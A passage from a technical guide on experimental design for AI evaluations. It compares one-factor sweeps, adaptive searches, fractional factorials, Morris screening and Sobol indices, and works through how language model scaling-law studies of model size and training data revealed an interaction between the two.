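Comparing designs by how much of the input space they cover overstates the case against one-factor sweeps. If the inputs don't interact and each has a straight-line effect, the experimenter can predict the result for every combination of high and low settings by adding up the separate effects. If they do interact, a small factorial also leaves most combinations untested, since 32 runs cover only about 3% of the 1,024 combinations for ten inputs. The stronger objection to one-factor sweeps is that their runs stay close to the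 baseline. If the ten inputs form a cube centred on the baseline, its corners are more than three times as far from the centre as any of those runs.

### When one at a time does well

*Use Factorial Design To Improve Experimental Reproducibility* (2018) claims that Fisher proved the one-at-a-time rule "decisively wrong". That claim is too strong, because an experimenter may have aims other than estimating effects efficiently.

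Daniel (1973) points out that one-at-a-time experiments are efficient when random error is small compared with the expected effects. Interactions between pairs of factors can bias the estimates, but the experimenter can check for this with a few more runs. In the reactor, the run with all factors low gave 61%, raising only the catalyst gave 63%, and raising only the temperature gave 69%. One more run with both high gave 94%, so the interaction contrast is $94 - 63 - 69 + 61 = 23$ points.

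Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer, in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, compared two ways to improve a system with the same number of runs. One was a simulated adaptive search, in which the experimenter changes one factor at a time and keeps each change that gives the best result so far. The other used orthogonal arrays, which are small balanced fractions of a factorial. The data came from 27 published experiments with 66 measured outcomes.

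The table shows how much of the possible improvement each method achieved on average, with the adaptive search first. The noise levels are the standard deviation of the random error relative to the variation caused by the factors.

| Share of factor variation due to interactions | No noise | Noise half as large | Noise equally large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 100% / 99% | 89% / 92% | 69% / 75% |
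| 10% to 25% | 96% / 90% | 83% / 84% | 64% / 70% |
| 25% to 50% | 86% / 67% | 72% / 64% | 56% / 50% |
| Over 50% | 80% / 39% | 70% / 35% | 59% / 35% |

One-at-a-time experiments give the least biased estimates when interactions are weak, but the adaptive search had its largest advantage when interactions were strong. With a very small array, the experimenter can mistake an interaction between two factors for the effect of a third and choose a bad setting. The adaptive search keeps only combinations that worked when tried. Frey and colleagues compared it with the smallest arrays and used systems with at most six factors, so a larger factorial might do better.

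In the reactor data, an adaptive search that starts with every factor low and changes them in the listed order reaches 94% in six runs. The best of all 32 combinations reaches 98%. We tried all 120 possible orders. The search ends at 94% or more in 100 of them, but in the other 20 it raises the concentration before the temperature and gets stuck between 78% and 82%.

Most AI evaluations don't meet these conditions. Daniel suggested using one-at-a-time plans only for effects of at least $4\sigma$. On a benchmark of 200 tasks with the run variance of 1/6 used above, $\sigma$ is 2.9 points, so an effect would have to be at least about 12 points. Removing a major tool might have an effect that large, but rewording a prompt rarely would. Averaging four runs of each configuration lowers the threshold to about 6 points but takes four times the compute.

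Adaptive searches also suit experiments whose results arrive one by one. An evaluator can usually run many configurations in parallel, so waiting for each result before choosing the next run only adds delay. It also prevents the evaluator from randomising the run order to guard against model updates. Adaptive search makes more sense for a developer who is tuning an expensive agent and will check the final version on fresh tasks.

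### Running half of the combinations

A fractional factorial saves runs by leaving out some combinations, but this confounds some effects, meaning they always change together and the experimenter can't separate them. In an example from *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025), every run at 250° uses 1.0% catalyst and every run at 200° uses 1.5%. Nobody could tell from those runs whether the temperature or the catalyst changed the yield.

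The trick is to confound the effects of interest only with effects that are probably negligible. To test five inputs, A to E, in 16 runs, the experimenter:

1. Writes out the 16 combinations of A, B, C and D, coding low as −1 and high as +1.
2. Sets E in each run to the product of the other four codes, so $E = ABCD$.
3. Runs the 16 combinations in random order.
4. Estimates each main effect from the average at +1 minus the average at −1.
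5. Estimates each interaction between two inputs in the same way, using the product of their codes.

In the first combination, A to D are all −1, so E is +1. In the second, only A is +1, so E is −1.

Multiplying the codes shows which effects the design confounds. Since $E = ABCD$ in every run, the main effect of E is inseparable from the interaction of A, B, C and D. $BD = ACE$ also holds in every run, so the interaction of B and D is inseparable from that of A, C and E. Every main effect is confounded with a four-input interaction, and every two-input interaction with a three-input one.

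*Fractional Factorial Design*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, does this with the reactor data. The table compares the largest effects with those from the full experiment.

| Effect | 16 runs | 32 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst (B) | 20.5 | 19.5 |
| Temperature (D) | 12.25 | 10.75 |
| Concentration (E) | −6.25 | −6.25 |
| Catalyst and temperature (BD) | 10.75 | 13.25 |
| Temperature and concentration (DE) | −9.5 | −11.0 |

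Analyzing only half the runs identifies the same five effects. The estimated interaction between catalyst and temperature is 2.5 points lower because it also includes the three-factor interaction ACE, which is −2.5 in the full data.

A one-at-a-time experiment on five inputs that also tests every pair needs one baseline run, five single changes and ten double changes. That makes 16 runs, the same as the half-fraction, but each single effect has a standard error of $1.41\sigma$, compared with $0.5\sigma$ for the half-fraction.

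Smaller fractions of a factorial design confound more effects. An eight-run array can test seven inputs, but it confounds every main effect with interactions between pairs of inputs. Arrays of this kind did badly in the simulations by Frey and colleagues when interactions were strong.

### Repeated sweeps and shares of variance

The Morris method changes one input at a time, starting from several random settings of all the inputs. From each starting point, the experimenter changes every input once, in random order, leaving each change in place. Each step gives the effect of one input at one setting of the others. With $k$ inputs, this takes $k+1$ runs per starting point.

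For each input, the experimenter calculates the average size of the effect, ignoring its sign, and how much the effect varies between walks. If the average size is small, the input probably doesn't matter. If the effect varies a lot, the input interacts with others, its effect is nonlinear, or the runs are noisy.

Sobol indices instead divide up the variance of the result. The first-order index of input $X_i$ is the share of the variance that the input explains alone, and the total index adds its share in every interaction:

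$$S_i = \frac{\text{Var}\left(E[Y \mid X_i]\right)}{\text{Var}(Y)}, \qquad T_i = \frac{E\left[\text{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})\right]}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

Here $Y$ is the result, $E$ is an average and $X_{\sim i}$ means all inputs except $X_i$. For $T_i$, we hold every other input fixed, measure how much the result varies as $X_i$ changes, and average this over the other inputs' settings.

We can calculate both sets of measures exactly for the reactor, because all 32 combinations are available.

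| Factor | Average effect | Average size, ignoring sign | Standard deviation of the effect | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed rate | −1.4 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 0.2% | 2.8% |
| Catalyst | 19.5 | 19.5 | 13.9 | 43.8% | 66.3% |
| Stirring speed | −0.6 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Temperature | 10.8 | 17.4 | 17.6 | 13.3% | 48.8% |
| Concentration | −6.3 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 4.5% | 20.7% |

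Concentration's total index is more than four times its first-order index, because raising concentration usually helps a little at the low temperature and always hurts at the high one. The first-order index alone therefore makes concentration look unimportant. The first-order indices add up to 62%, so interactions account for the other 38%, apart from measurement error. The total indices add up to more than 100% because each interaction counts towards every factor in it.

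Estimating Sobol indices takes many runs when the inputs have many possible values. For $k$ inputs, the standard method takes $k+2$ runs per random sample and often uses hundreds of samples, so five inputs with 500 samples would take 3,500 runs. This is practical for a fast computer simulation but rarely for an agent benchmark. If each input has only two levels, the evaluator can calculate the indices from a factorial design instead. The 86% of variance that tool use explained in Liu's scaffold experiment is a first-order Sobol index. Noise between runs inflates the total indices, so the evaluator should repeat some runs to estimate the noise and subtract its share of the variance.

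### Two experiments on prompts

*TCARD* (Xie, Lekivetz and Deng, 2026) screened 15 instructions that people commonly add to prompts, such as "Think through this step by step." Long lists of instructions can confuse a model, so each prompt contained exactly three, which gives 455 possible prompts. The main experiment tested 21 of them, chosen so that each instruction appeared about equally often and each pair appeared as evenly as possible. Each run scored Llama 3.1 8B on the same 200 GSM8K problems at temperature zero.

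Xie and colleagues began their experiment with a one-factor-at-a-time pilot of 16 runs, each on 50 problems. They used its rough estimates of the effect sizes to tune three versions of their design. They also tested several other ways of choosing the 21 prompts.

Two instructions appeared harmful in all three tuned designs: one to define variables and set up equations, and one to organise the information in a table. In two of the three, the instructions to solve each part separately and to think step by step were helpful. In the third, none of the 15 effects was statistically significant when all were estimated together.

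Xie and colleagues then built prompts from each design's three best and three worst instructions and tested them on new problems, where the model scored about 83% with no added instructions. The worst three lowered the score by 4 to 7 points for eight of the nine designs, all except one of the tuned designs. For the other two tuned designs, the best three raised the score by 1.8 and 1.1 points, with standard errors of 1.6 and 1.3. A random choice of 21 prompts also gave a gain of 1.1 points. The experiment is good evidence that some instructions lower the score, but not that the tuned designs are better at finding helpful ones.

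Every prompt in this design has three instructions, so adding one means leaving out another. Each estimated effect is therefore relative to the other instructions, not to an empty prompt. The 21 runs also could not measure most interactions. Each prompt contains three pairs of instructions, so the runs covered at most 63 of the 105 pairs that 15 instructions can form, and at least 42 pairs never appeared.

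In *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments*, Yu, Zhao and Zhu (2026) varied four features of a prompt asking deepseek-v4pro for a proof in mathematical statistics: whether the model's role came before or after the problem, whether the prompt included formulas, whether it was long or short, and whether it described the role precisely or vaguely. They ran each of the 16 combinations eight times, for 128 responses. A fixed rule gave each response up to six points for the steps of the proof and subtracted one point per thousand tokens.

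The main question was whether the position of the role and the use of formulas had effects large enough to matter. Yu and colleagues checked the evidence after each batch, using a test that stays valid however often the experimenter checks. With their balanced design, they could conclude after four of the eight batches that both effects were below the threshold. Three competing procedures were still inconclusive after all eight batches.

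The estimated coefficients were −0.055 for placing the role after the problem and 0.283 for including formulas. Yu and colleagues call the gain from formulas modest and probably not worth much effort. But they coded each feature as −1 or +1, so each coefficient is half the difference between the two settings. Including formulas therefore improved the result by about 0.57 points, and their threshold of 0.5, which they describe as about half a point, corresponds to a full point. The estimates also come from one proof exercise, so they are weak evidence about other tasks.

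For larger experiments, a balanced array can test seven features in 16 runs instead of the 128 needed to test every combination. Interactions between pairs of features don't bias the estimates of main effects, but the experimenter can't estimate those interactions separately.

### Choosing a design

Flooding and factorial designs work well together. An evaluator can supply enough tokens, turns and time in every run that adding more would not change the score, and use the factorial design for inputs that can't be supplied in excess, such as the prompt and scaffold. The budget has to be large enough for the most demanding combination, or a shortage in some runs will look like an interaction between factors.

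The size of a full factorial design depends on the number of levels as well as the number of inputs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) notes that $k$ inputs with $L$ levels each have $L^k$ combinations. Five prompts, four scaffolds and three models make 60 combinations. The guide recommends one-at-a-time sweeps as a quick first look when there are many inputs and little time.

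| Purpose | Inputs | Cost per run | Expected interactions | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure one input for a fixed product | 1 | Any | Irrelevant if the product won't change | One-factor sweep |
| Improve a system quickly | Up to 6 | High | Any, if noise is small | Adaptive one-at-a-time search |
| Estimate effects and interactions | 2 to 4 | Low or moderate | Likely | Full factorial |
| Estimate effects and interactions | 5 or 6 | Moderate | Mostly between pairs | Half-fraction |
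| Find the few inputs that matter | 7 or more | High | Weak, or to be studied later | Small fraction, then a factorial on those inputs |
| Find which graded inputs matter | 7 or more | Low | Unknown | Morris method |
| Divide up the variation in scores | Few | Very low | Strong | Sobol indices |

Suppose an evaluator can run a 200-task benchmark at most 32 times, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The standard errors below include only this variation.

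| Design | How it uses the runs | Inputs | Standard error of an effect | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single comparison | 16 at each of two levels | 1 | 1.0 | None |
| One at a time | Baseline 12 times, each change 4 times | 5 | 1.7 | None |
| Adaptive search | 6 configurations, 5 times each (2 runs left) | 5 | 1.8 | Can benefit from them but not measure them |
| Morris method | 5 walks of 6 runs (2 left) | 5 | 1.8 | Suggests which inputs have them |
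| Half-fraction, repeated | 16 combinations, twice each | 5 | 1.0 | All pairs, if three-input interactions are negligible |
| Full factorial | 32 combinations, once each | 5 | 1.0 | All |
| Half-fraction | 32 of 64 combinations, once each | 6 | 1.0 | All pairs, if four-input interactions are negligible |
| Small fraction | 32 of 65,536 combinations | 16 | 1.0 | Pairs confounded with one another |

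With the runs needed for a single comparison, the evaluator can test five or six inputs with equal precision, but interactions remain harder to detect. The full interaction contrast is twice Yates's version, so its standard error is 2.0 points, and it would have to be nearly 6 points for the evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

With five inputs, it makes sense to split the 32 runs into two stages. The evaluator first runs a half-fraction of 16 combinations, then uses the results to decide how to use the other 16 runs. If a two-input interaction looks large but might really involve three inputs, running the remaining 16 combinations completes the factorial and distinguishes the two possibilities. If the scores look noisy, repeating the first 16 combinations gives a direct estimate of the noise.

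## A case worked through: model size and training data

The closest large-scale equivalent of flooding in AI took place in training rather than evaluation. From 2020 onwards, researchers trained hundreds of language models to find out how model size and the amount of training text affect how well a model predicts text. They first measured the effect of each input with the other in ample supply. Later experiments overturned one of their main conclusions and showed that the two inputs interact.

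Researchers measure success in these experiments by the loss. At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability $p$ to the token that came next, its loss at that point is $-\ln p$, and researchers average this over a large text the model hasn't seen. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 2.3 corresponds to a typical probability of 10%. Model size, $N$, is the number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts. $D$ is the number of training tokens. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, a total called compute, or $C$.

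### Each input with the other in excess

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the embedding parameters, which translate tokens into numbers. To isolate the parameter count, $N$, they trained each model on their whole dataset of about 22 billion tokens until it had almost stopped improving. The loss followed a power law, $L = (N_c/N)^{0.076}$, where $N_c$ is a constant. To isolate the dataset size, $D$, they swapped the roles, as a chemist would, and trained one large model, with about 700 million parameters, on smaller and smaller parts of the dataset. They stopped each run when the loss on unseen text no longer fell. This gave an exponent of 0.095. Doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and doubling the data by about 6%, as long as the other input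 isn't limiting the improvement.

They then varied both inputs and fitted a joint formula:

$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

The fitted exponents were $\alpha_N = 0.076$ and $\alpha_D = 0.103$. With unlimited data, the second term vanishes and the formula reduces to the law for $N$ alone. When the two terms are equal, the slope of log loss against log $N$ is half as steep, at 0.038. With the fitted constants, the terms are equal for a billion-parameter model with a dataset of about 5 billion tokens. So 0.076 is the exponent for model size only when data are plentiful.

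Their test of whether data were plentiful resembles the search for a plateau in a token budget. They estimated that the loss varies by about 0.02 between runs with different random seeds, and treated a shortage as harmless if it cost less than that. This gives the rule

$$D \gtrsim 5{,}000 \times N^{0.74}$$

or about 23 billion tokens for a billion parameters, slightly more than they had. The required amount grows with the model, so a dataset that floods a small model can starve a large one.

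The rule concerns the size of the dataset, not the length of training. A standard run lasted 250,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, for a total of 131 billion tokens, or six passes through the data. The experiment could show that a larger dataset would hardly reduce overfitting, but it couldn't rule out that the model would improve with longer training on fresh text.

### Settings that were the same for every model

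Kaplan and colleagues also asked how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data. They concluded that the best model size $N$ grows with compute $C$ as $C^{0.73}$, and that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Many developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

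Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found an exponent of about 0.50 for model size, so size and data should grow in equal proportion. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.73 makes the best model 155 times larger, while an exponent of 0.50 makes it 32 times larger. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data, and it did better on a wide range of tasks.

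They suspected that the learning rate schedule had caused the error. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the parameters. It usually rises during a warmup period and then decays, and the earlier experiments had used the same schedule for every model. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation by reproducing the original experiment with models of 5 to 901 million parameters on two datasets, then correcting one thing at a time. The table gives the exponent after each step and the range of the best number of tokens per parameter across compute budgets.

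| Setup | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 experiment | 0.864 | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer included in compute | 0.699 | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup scaled to model size | 0.603 | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to the length of each run | 0.574 | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimiser tuned to model size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

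The reproduction starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw exponent in 2020 was 0.88. They lowered it to 0.73 by correcting for their large batch size (the number of tokens the model processes before each update).

The first correction is to count the compute used by a model's last layer, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token. The 2020 count left this out, which understated compute by about 10% for the largest models in the reproduction and about 90% for the smallest.

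The warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters needs only 100 million tokens, so its whole training run would fit into the first fifteenth of the warmup. For a model with 901 million parameters, the same warmup takes up 9% of the run. At low compute budgets, the best strategy was to train a very small model long enough to get past the warmup. This made the best model size rise too steeply as compute increased.

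Batch size had a similar effect. With about 524,000 tokens per update, the 5-million-parameter model would get only 190 updates from its 100 million tokens, while the 901-million-parameter model would get 34,000. Porian and colleagues tested small models to find suitable batch sizes and learning rates, then extrapolated to larger ones. Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimiser each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at small scales but barely changed it at large ones.

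Learning rate decay, the originally suspected cause, changed the exponent by only 0.03, even though it lowered the loss more as compute increased. A setting held constant can therefore affect large and small models differently without distorting this result much. The exponent changes only if the setting alters which model is best at a given budget, and alters it more at some budgets than at others.

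The corrections were cumulative, so the effect of each might depend on the order in which they were made. A further experiment, with a tuned optimiser but the original compute count and warmup, provides a partial check. It gave an exponent of 0.717 on RefinedWeb, so tuning lowered the exponent by 0.118 under the original conditions, compared with 0.105 after the other two corrections. The difference is within the uncertainty of the estimates, so there is no sign that the effect of tuning depended on the other corrections.

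Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give a partly different account, attributing most of the discrepancy to leaving out embedding parameters in a study of small models. By their formula, embedding parameters add about 10 million to a model with 10 million other parameters, roughly doubling its size, but add only 5% to a model with a billion. They simulated training runs from Hoffmann and colleagues' law over the range of sizes used in 2020, left out embedding parameters as the 2020 study did, and got exponents between 0.74 and 0.78.

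Their simulation contained no faulty warmup or batch size, so the counting error alone could produce something close to 0.73. That error doesn't explain the raw figure of 0.88. Their own training runs also used models with fewer than 5 million parameters. In both accounts, the counting mattered and decay mattered little.

More recent experiments confirm that large and small models need different settings. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, searched for the best learning rate and batch size for models from 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters. By their fitted law, the best learning rate for the largest model is less than a quarter of that for the smallest, for the same number of tokens. Any single rate would therefore handicap some of the models. Decay also helped the larger models more when the other settings were the same.

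### How much data would be a true excess

Hoffmann and colleagues replaced the joint formula with a simpler one:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}$$

The floor $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training. To flood the model with data, an experimenter would have to make the third term negligible.

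Suppose we count it as negligible when it is less than 1% of the size term. Setting $B/D^\beta$ equal to a hundredth of $A/N^\alpha$ and solving for $D$ gives

$$D = \left(\frac{100\,B\,N^\alpha}{A}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The answer depends heavily on the constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 245 training runs from a published graph, left out five outliers, and refitted the law to the rest. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the original paper had also rounded the exponents. The table applies the formula with each set of constants to a billion-parameter model.

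| Constants | $E$ | $A$ | $\alpha$ | $B$ | $\beta$ | Size term | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rounded | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 0.35 | $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Original, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.36 | $5.6 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Refit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 | 0.36 | $5.8 \times 10^{15}$ |

Even the smallest figure is about 4,000 times the data Chinchilla used. Training a billion-parameter model, one-seventieth the size of Chinchilla, on that much text would take 60 times Chinchilla's compute.

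A hundredfold excess is enough to keep a reactant's concentration constant, but here the excess has to make the effect of data disappear, and that effect shrinks very slowly as data is added. Under the refitted law, the data term equals the size term at about 20 billion tokens. Reducing it to a hundredth of that takes $100^{1/0.3658}$, or about 290,000, times as much data. The 2020 standard, that a data shortage should raise the loss by less than 0.02, is easier to meet but still requires about 50 trillion tokens under the same law.

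Under this law, repeating a smaller dataset would not supply that much data, because the law assumes that the model sees every token only once, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out. Flooding in the other direction, with an enormous model and limited data, may make the loss worse. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a formula in which, for any fixed amount of data, the best achievable loss rises once the model exceeds a critical size, even with unlimited compute.

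### Replacing the excess with a fitted constant

If the law is right, an experimenter doesn't need an excess of data to isolate the effect of model size. The refitted law gives a size term of 0.80 for a model with 100 million parameters and 0.36 for one with a billion. Models trained on the same data have the same floor and the same data term, so the difference between these two models' losses is 0.44 whether both see 2 billion tokens or 2 trillion. Subtracting the losses removes the effect of data, just as dividing one rate by another removes the effect of B.

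Fitting the whole law also estimates the loss at infinite $D$ from runs at finite $D$, and this estimate is much less secure. The three sets of constants above agree closely on the size term but differ by a factor of 200 on the data needed for a true excess. They can differ this much because the runs don't clearly separate the floor from the data term. At 100 billion tokens, for example, the two terms add up to 2.00 with the unrounded original constants and 2.01 with the refitted ones. Compared with the refit, the original fit puts more of this sum into the data term, which more data can reduce, and less into the floor.

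Other training runs show the same ambiguity. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of runs and searched for laws of this form that fitted the results at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. At up to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the laws' predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Some of the difference arises because the standard procedure doesn't find the best fit. But in a simulated example, the predictions of two laws with fitting errors within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75.

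A fitted constant can therefore replace an excess for comparing models within the range of the experiments, but it is a poor substitute for observing the plateau. Even the comparison depends on the terms being additive, so that $N$ has the same effect at every level of $D$.

### Size and data interact

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Skaling*. They used Farseer, a published set of 404 training runs, with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters trained on 1 to 512 billion tokens. They estimated the mixed derivative of the loss, $\partial^2 L/\partial N\,\partial D$, from neighbouring runs. This derivative is the continuous version of the interaction contrast and measures how the effect of a small increase in $N$ changes as $D$ increases.

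If the loss is the sum of a term for $N$, a term for $D$ and a constant, its mixed derivative is zero whatever form the terms take. The estimated mixed derivatives were nonzero across the whole grid and mostly negative. Increasing size and data together lowered the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. This interaction was easy to miss because the change in each input's effect as the other varied looked almost negligible when plotted on its own.

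They proposed adding one exponent to the law:

$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}\right)^k$$

With $k = 1$, this is the additive law. The best fit to the Farseer runs was $k = 0.41$. The 2020 formula also raises a sum to a power, so it contains an interaction that the 2022 law lacks.

Raising the sum to a positive power ensures that more of either input always lowers the predicted loss. Adding a term such as $G/(N^\mu D^\nu)$ to the additive law would be a more obvious remedy, but $G$ would have to be negative to match the negative mixed derivative. With the exponents that the data imply, the formula would then predict that enlarging an already large model makes it worse when data are scarce.

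We can use the constants that Videau and colleagues report for the full Farseer grid to calculate how much a model gains when it grows from 100 million to a billion parameters.

| Training tokens | Loss, 100 million parameters | Loss, 1 billion parameters | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.52 | 1.42 | 0.10 |
| 10 billion | 1.23 | 1.08 | 0.14 |
| 100 billion | 1.07 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
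| Unlimited | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.24 |

An experimenter would measure a gain of 0.24 if the models were flooded with data, but 0.10 if they were trained on a billion tokens. Under an additive law, the gain would be the same in all four rows.

Whether this counts as an interaction depends on the scale, as it does for scores. If we subtract the floor from the loss and raise the result to the power $1/k$, or about 2.4, we get $A/N^\alpha + B/D^\beta$, which has no interaction. Taking logarithms, the usual choice in chemistry, doesn't remove the interaction, so here the experimenter has to estimate the right scale from the data.

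Ajroldi and colleagues found the same pattern in their own runs. They fitted both laws to models of up to 983 million parameters and predicted the loss of a model with 1.7 billion. The typical error was 0.0174 with the additive law and 0.0056 with the extra exponent, which they estimated at 0.41. They tuned the learning rate and batch size for each combination of model size and data, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the interaction.

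The interaction varies in strength. For a set of runs on computer code and for the runs behind the 2022 law, Videau and colleagues estimated $k$ at between 0.77 and 0.90, and the extra exponent improved predictions much less consistently. They caution that training settings can change the apparent interaction, and that poor tuning might make it look weaker than it is. A warmup that handicaps only small models could do this, since it changes the results at only one edge of the grid.

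### Two sweeps against a full grid

Videau and colleagues also compared one-factor sweeps with a full grid. In one sweep they varied the amount of data for the smallest models, and in the other they varied model size on the smallest amounts of data. On Farseer, the two sweeps took about a tenth of the compute of the full grid. They fitted both laws to each set of runs, then predicted the loss of models that were larger than any in the fit and trained on more data. They repeated this with runs they had trained themselves. The table shows the average percentage error of these predictions.

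| Training runs | Law | Fitted to the full grid | Fitted to the two sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | Without interaction | 2.5% | 9.8% |
| Farseer | With interaction | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| Their own | Without interaction | 5.2% | 14.6% |
| Their own | With interaction | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The calculated losses above show how an error of this size could arise. Suppose an experimenter has the losses for a small model on 1 billion tokens (1.52), a large model on 1 billion (1.42) and a small model on 100 billion (1.07). Enlarging the model lowered the loss by 0.10 at 1 billion tokens, so without an interaction the large model on 100 billion should reach $1.07 - 0.10 = 0.97$. The law with the interaction gives 0.89, so the prediction is 9% too high.

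These sweeps are the opposite of flooding, because they hold the other input low. Videau and colleagues justify them by pointing out that unlimited data would isolate the effect of size, and then argue that any fixed amount of data will do. The errors of 1.5% and 1.2% show that this works with the right formula. Without that formula, the experimenter takes an effect of size measured with scarce data and applies it to cases where data are plentiful.

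The other input is held low to save compute. Training a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes a thousand times the compute of training 100 million parameters on 1 billion tokens. Flooding would put every run at the edge of the grid that requires the most compute.

The full-grid results on Farseer are weaker evidence for the interaction than they look, because the two laws had nearly equal errors and a different fitting method changed their order. Videau and colleagues refitted the laws to differences in loss between pairs of runs, which cancels the floor, and estimated the floor afterwards. The error of the law without an interaction fell from 2.5% to 0.8%, so much of its error on the grid had come from a badly estimated floor. The error of the law with an interaction fell only to about 1.6%. But when they refitted the law without an interaction to the two sweeps, its error was still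 7.8%, so a better estimate of the floor couldn't make up for the missing interaction.

The distant test on Farseer contains only seven runs, and the one on their own data only three. The law with the interaction predicted the Farseer runs better when fitted to the sweeps than to the grid, but this is probably a quirk of those seven runs and not a reason to prefer sweeps.

The choice of law changes the recommended ratio of training tokens to parameters. For a training run with $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, about 35 times Chinchilla's compute, the additive law fitted to Farseer gives a ratio of around 380, while the law with an interaction gives between 20 and 40. On Videau and colleagues' own runs, though, the ratio given by the law with an interaction rises with compute rather than falling, so the direction of the trend isn't general.

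### From loss to task scores

All of these laws describe how well a model predicts text, which is not what a capability evaluation measures. The loss is an average over every token in a large sample of text. Ajroldi and colleagues measured it on 838 million tokens, which is one reason they could tell an error of 0.0056 from one of 0.0174. A benchmark with a few hundred tasks is far less precise and could easily miss an interaction this strong.

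A lower loss also doesn't show what improved. Most tokens in ordinary text have little to do with whether a model can repair a program or solve an equation. Loss is an average, so a difference of 0.1 between two models could be spread over all the text or concentrated in the passages that require a particular skill. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss on books or Wikipedia fell in parallel with its loss on the text it was trained to predict, but this is still a result about predicting text.

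Porian and colleagues note as a limitation that most of the abilities people test by prompting a model don't appear in models as small as theirs, and that predicting those abilities from small models is an unsolved problem. A developer can use an exponent of 0.50 to divide compute between model size and training data for the lowest loss, but not to predict how many more tasks the resulting model will solve.

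Comparisons between loss and task scores are encouraging but rough. Ajroldi and colleagues tested their models on a standard set of language tasks and found that errors generally fell as compute increased. The smallest model's errors soon levelled off even with more training text, while the larger models kept improving. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the MMLU knowledge test, over 7 points more than Gopher. The scaling law had correctly predicted which of the two would have the lower loss, but it could not have predicted the size of the difference in their MMLU scores.
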